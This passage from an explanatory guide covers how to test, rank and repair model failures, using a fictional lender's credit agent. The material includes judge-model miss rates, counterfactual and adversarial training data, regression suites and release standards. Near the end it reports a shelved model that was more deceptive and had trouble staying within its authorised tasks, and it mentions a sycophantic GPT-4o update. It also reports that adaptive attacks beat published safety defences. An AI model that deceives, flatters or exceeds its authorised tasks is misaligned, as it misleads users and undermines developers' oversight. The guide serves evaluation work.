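| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A developer using the HarmBench classifier would conclude that Llama 3 is safer, and one using OpenAI Moderation would conclude the opposite. The human labels show little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 harmful Llama 3 responses, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged dozens of harmless responses, mostly refusals to help with bombs or other weapons. It receives only the response, so the word "bomb" in a refusal can trigger a flag.

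High overall agreement can hide this problem. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, but most of those were easy cases. Of the 48 responses that the human labelled harmful, 39 were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. The failure rate also depends on the cutoff. For one judge, which scored harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5. The experiment used only one human labeller and two old models, so it can't show which judge is best in general.

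*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that the choice of judge can reverse a conclusion about whether a safeguard works. It cites an experiment by Eiras and colleagues in which modest changes in style increased a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. An update that only changes how a model writes could therefore look like a safety improvement.

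A judge that is equally unreliable on every kind of failure gets the rates wrong but keeps the order. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches and a the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The observed rate is

s · p + a · (1 − p)

which rises with p as long as s is greater than a. The order can change when s and a differ between kinds of failure. Suppose the lender's agent writes to applicants, and a judge model checks the letters:

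| Failure | True rate | Failures caught | Good letters flagged | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invents a reason for the refusal | 3% | 40% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Is rude | 1% | 95% | 1% | 1.9% |

The lender would fix rudeness first, although invented reasons are three times as common. To correct the order, people can label a random sample of the flagged and unflagged letters. For each kind of failure, they can then estimate s, the share of letters with the failure that are flagged for it, and a, the share of letters without the failure that are flagged for it, and calculate the true rate as (observed rate − a) / (s − a).

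### Ranking by frequency and severity

Frequency alone is a poor guide, because an invented reason may cost someone a loan while a rude letter only annoys them. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, borrow the definition of risk from decision theory. If P(x) is the share of real inputs that are x, and L(x) is the damage done by the model's output on x, then

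risk = Σ P(x) · L(x)

Each cause of failure contributes to the expected damage according to how often it occurs in deployment, multiplied by the average damage per case. Schwerdtner and colleagues argue for this measure over one that considers only the worst case, because a disturbance that almost never happens can matter less than a milder one that happens regularly.

The lender's list might look like this, with damage to applicants included:

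| Failure | Cases per 100,000 applications | Damage per case | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misjudges a seasonal worker | 1,000 | £400 | £400,000 |
| Approves a loan without checking identity | 20 | £8,000 | £160,000 |
| Gives the wrong reason for a refusal | 3,000 | £20 | £60,000 |
| Sends the whole customer database to a stranger | 0.001 | £50 million | £50,000 |

Ranked by expected damage, the most common failure comes third and the leak comes last. But the leak's rank depends on an estimate that it occurs in one case in 100 million, which the lender can't check. After 300,000 tests without a leak, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the expected damage would be £50 million, more than a hundred times that of any other failure on the list. Lowering the upper bound to the estimated rate would take about 300 million ordinary tests without a leak.

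Multiplying also treats one loss of £50 million as equal to a thousand losses of £50,000. A lender with £30 million in reserves could survive many of the smaller losses, but the large one would bankrupt it. Failures like this belong on a separate list, which the lender deals with regardless of their estimated frequency. In this case it could take away the agent's permission to export the database, which doesn't require retraining.

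### Training on counterfactual variants

When developers do retrain, an obvious approach is to add the variants that exposed the failure to the training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, with no unnecessary changes. They trained a small neural network on 1,707 originals, on the same number of edited reviews, or on both:

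| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Training on both sets fixed the failure on edited reviews without lowering accuracy on the originals. It also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant clues such as a film's genre. But the combined training set was twice as large, and the same pool of editors, with the same habits, produced the edited reviews for both training and testing.

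*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) controlled for training set size. It used edited sentence pairs that the same project had collected for SNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It compared a model trained on 1,700 original examples and their edited versions, 8,300 in total, with a model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The two did about equally well on sentences from other sources, and both beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

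The model trained on edits did worse than either of the others on one test. In that test, the researchers added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which doesn't change the right answer. They suspect that the editors had often used negation to create contradictions, and that this strengthened the model's shortcut of treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can teach a model to ignore features that matter. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. An editor makes the true statement "The two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so the model learns to ignore it. It may then miss the error in "The three children are eating".

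They tested this by training on one kind of edit and testing on others, always with 1,400 examples. The table gives accuracy for some of the combinations:

| Training data | Word inserted | Word replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word inserted | 79.3% | 67.8% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Word replaced | 68.6% | 79.7% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

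Training on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and lowered it on the others shown. On a different task, question answering, training on word replacements also helped with several other kinds of edit, so the harm is not inevitable. Accuracy on sentences from other sources rose when the training set included more kinds of edit but stayed the same size.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) similarly found that, for classifying opinions, looser rewrites produced better training data than minimal edits, as long as they stayed fairly close to the original. Changing only one thing helps a tester isolate the cause of a failure, but a model trained on many such edits may learn about that one thing and little else.

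### Training on adversarial inputs

Inputs that people write to fool a model raise a similar problem. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either normally or with a bonus for fooling a model. Both groups saw the same passages. The researchers then trained the model RoBERTa on 11,300 questions of one kind or the other:

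| Training questions | Accuracy on questions that fooled BERT | Accuracy on normally written questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% |
| Written normally | 42.9% | 74.4% |

Training on adversarial data usually improved performance on adversarial tests collected by earlier researchers, but usually reduced it on 12 ordinary datasets from other sources. Adding the new adversarial questions to an existing training set, instead of training on them alone, had similar effects.

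That study collected a single round of questions. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of 550 new examples each on the SNLI task. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after each round. The researchers judged which data was best using a test set that experts had written without trying to fool any model.

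For the first four rounds, training on the first group's examples, which were written without a model, gave the highest accuracy. By the twentieth round, the model trained on the third group's examples made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the first group's. The third group had to keep finding new weaknesses as the model improved, and its examples were more varied.

The results conflict less than they seem to. A few rounds of difficult examples cover a few weaknesses, and training on them makes the model worse elsewhere. Many rounds can cover most of what a task requires, at least for a small task. Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages, the same ones in training and testing, so their result is no reason to expect 20 rounds to be enough for a general chatbot.

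Newer work builds training examples from the model's own mistakes. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that finds pictures matching a description. If someone asks for a girl in a red shirt on one type of swing and the model returns a picture that is right except for the type of swing, an image generator changes only the swing. The model then trains to rank the corrected picture high and the original low. A language model first checks that the returned picture is really a mistake, since it may also match the description.

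On two standard datasets, RePair ranked the right result first more often than the other augmentation methods, and it used 26% to 75% fewer generated examples than comparable methods. To limit side effects, it used only the ordinary examples in the main training objective and gave the corrected pairs a separate one. These experiments used a small retrieval model, so it is unclear whether the approach would help a chatbot or an agent as much.

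All this suggests that the lender should mix the seasonal workers' applications with plenty of ordinary ones, and vary the jobs, the length of the gaps and the sources of income. It should also compare the retrained model with one trained on the same number of extra ordinary applications. If that second model improves just as much, the variants were not worth the effort of making them.

### Retesting the repaired model

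Running the original failures again is a weak test, because the model may have memorised them. Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, split misclassified pictures into two sets before repairing anything. They used 1,031 of the pictures to find similar ones on the photo site Flickr, retrained the classifier with these, and tested it on the other 719. They also checked accuracy on the ordinary test set for the same 160 difficult classes:

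| Pictures added to training | Failures used for the repair | Failures held back | Ordinary test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0% | 0% | 62.9% |
| Random pictures of the same classes | 16.8% | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| Pictures similar to the failures | 36.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| Everything collected | 18.5% | 23.1% | 49.2% |

The score of 36.3% overstates how well the repair worked, because it comes from the same failures that guided the repair. The original model scores zero only because the researchers chose pictures it got wrong, so almost any retraining would fix some of them. Retraining on random pictures fixed 20.2%, so choosing similar pictures accounts for about 9 points of the 29.6%. Adding all the pictures fixed slightly more failures than adding random ones, but it ruined the model's ordinary performance.

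A sound retest for the lender would include several sets, which someone should put aside before the repair begins:

| Test set | Example | What a poor result suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original failures | The refused seasonal workers | The repair did not work |
| Fresh variants of the same cause | New applicants with other seasonal jobs and longer gaps | The model memorised the old examples |
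| Related causes | Parental leave, freelance income | The repair is too narrow |
| Opposite cases | Applicants who really have lost their jobs | The model now ignores gaps altogether |
| Original test set, by group | Past applicants of every kind | The repair damaged something else |
| Regression suite | Failures from earlier versions | An old failure has returned |

The related causes matter because training on one kind of edit can make a model worse at others, as Joshi and He found. The number of tests matters too. If the old model failed on half of the fresh variants and the new one passes 100 out of 100, the repair clearly helped, but the new model's failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

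### How a regression suite wears out

A regression suite is most informative when it is new. Once developers train a model on its tests, or on close copies of them, a pass may show only that the model has learned those tests.

The suite can also mislead developers who never train on it but use it to choose between versions. Suppose they build 20 versions of the credit model, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and run 100 tests on each. A typical version fails five tests. If the results differ only by chance, the best version has a better than even chance of failing at most one. In that case, the developers would release it believing they had cut the failure rate by at least 80%, although it is no better than the others.

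Srivastava and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. They cite a study of published defences against harmful requests. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the fixed tests reported for these defences, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The lender can slow this wear by storing the cause of each failure and a method for making variants, along with the original inputs. It can then generate new variants for each release and hide some from the developers. The old tests are still useful because a failure on one shows that an old problem has returned. If a judge model grades the suite, the lender should either keep the judge's version, instructions and cutoff the same or regrade the old model's outputs along with the new one's, so that a change in the judge isn't mistaken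 for a change in the model.

### Deciding whether to release

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risks" to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. This category covers the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

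The Act sets no failure rate above which the developer must withhold the model. The duty is narrower than error analysis because it concerns large-scale harms, such as serious threats to public health or safety. It would probably not cover a chatbot's tendency to misjudge seasonal workers.

Developers sometimes hold back a model that fails their own tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November,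 according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026).

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it had alignment tests and a standard that the model could fail to meet.

The lender should also set its standard before it sees the retest results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad number. It might decide that the new credit model may wrongly refuse at most 5% of reliable seasonal workers and must do no worse than the old model on any other large group. If the new model misses only the first target, the lender can still release it for everyone else and send seasonal workers' applications to a loan officer until the next version is ready.
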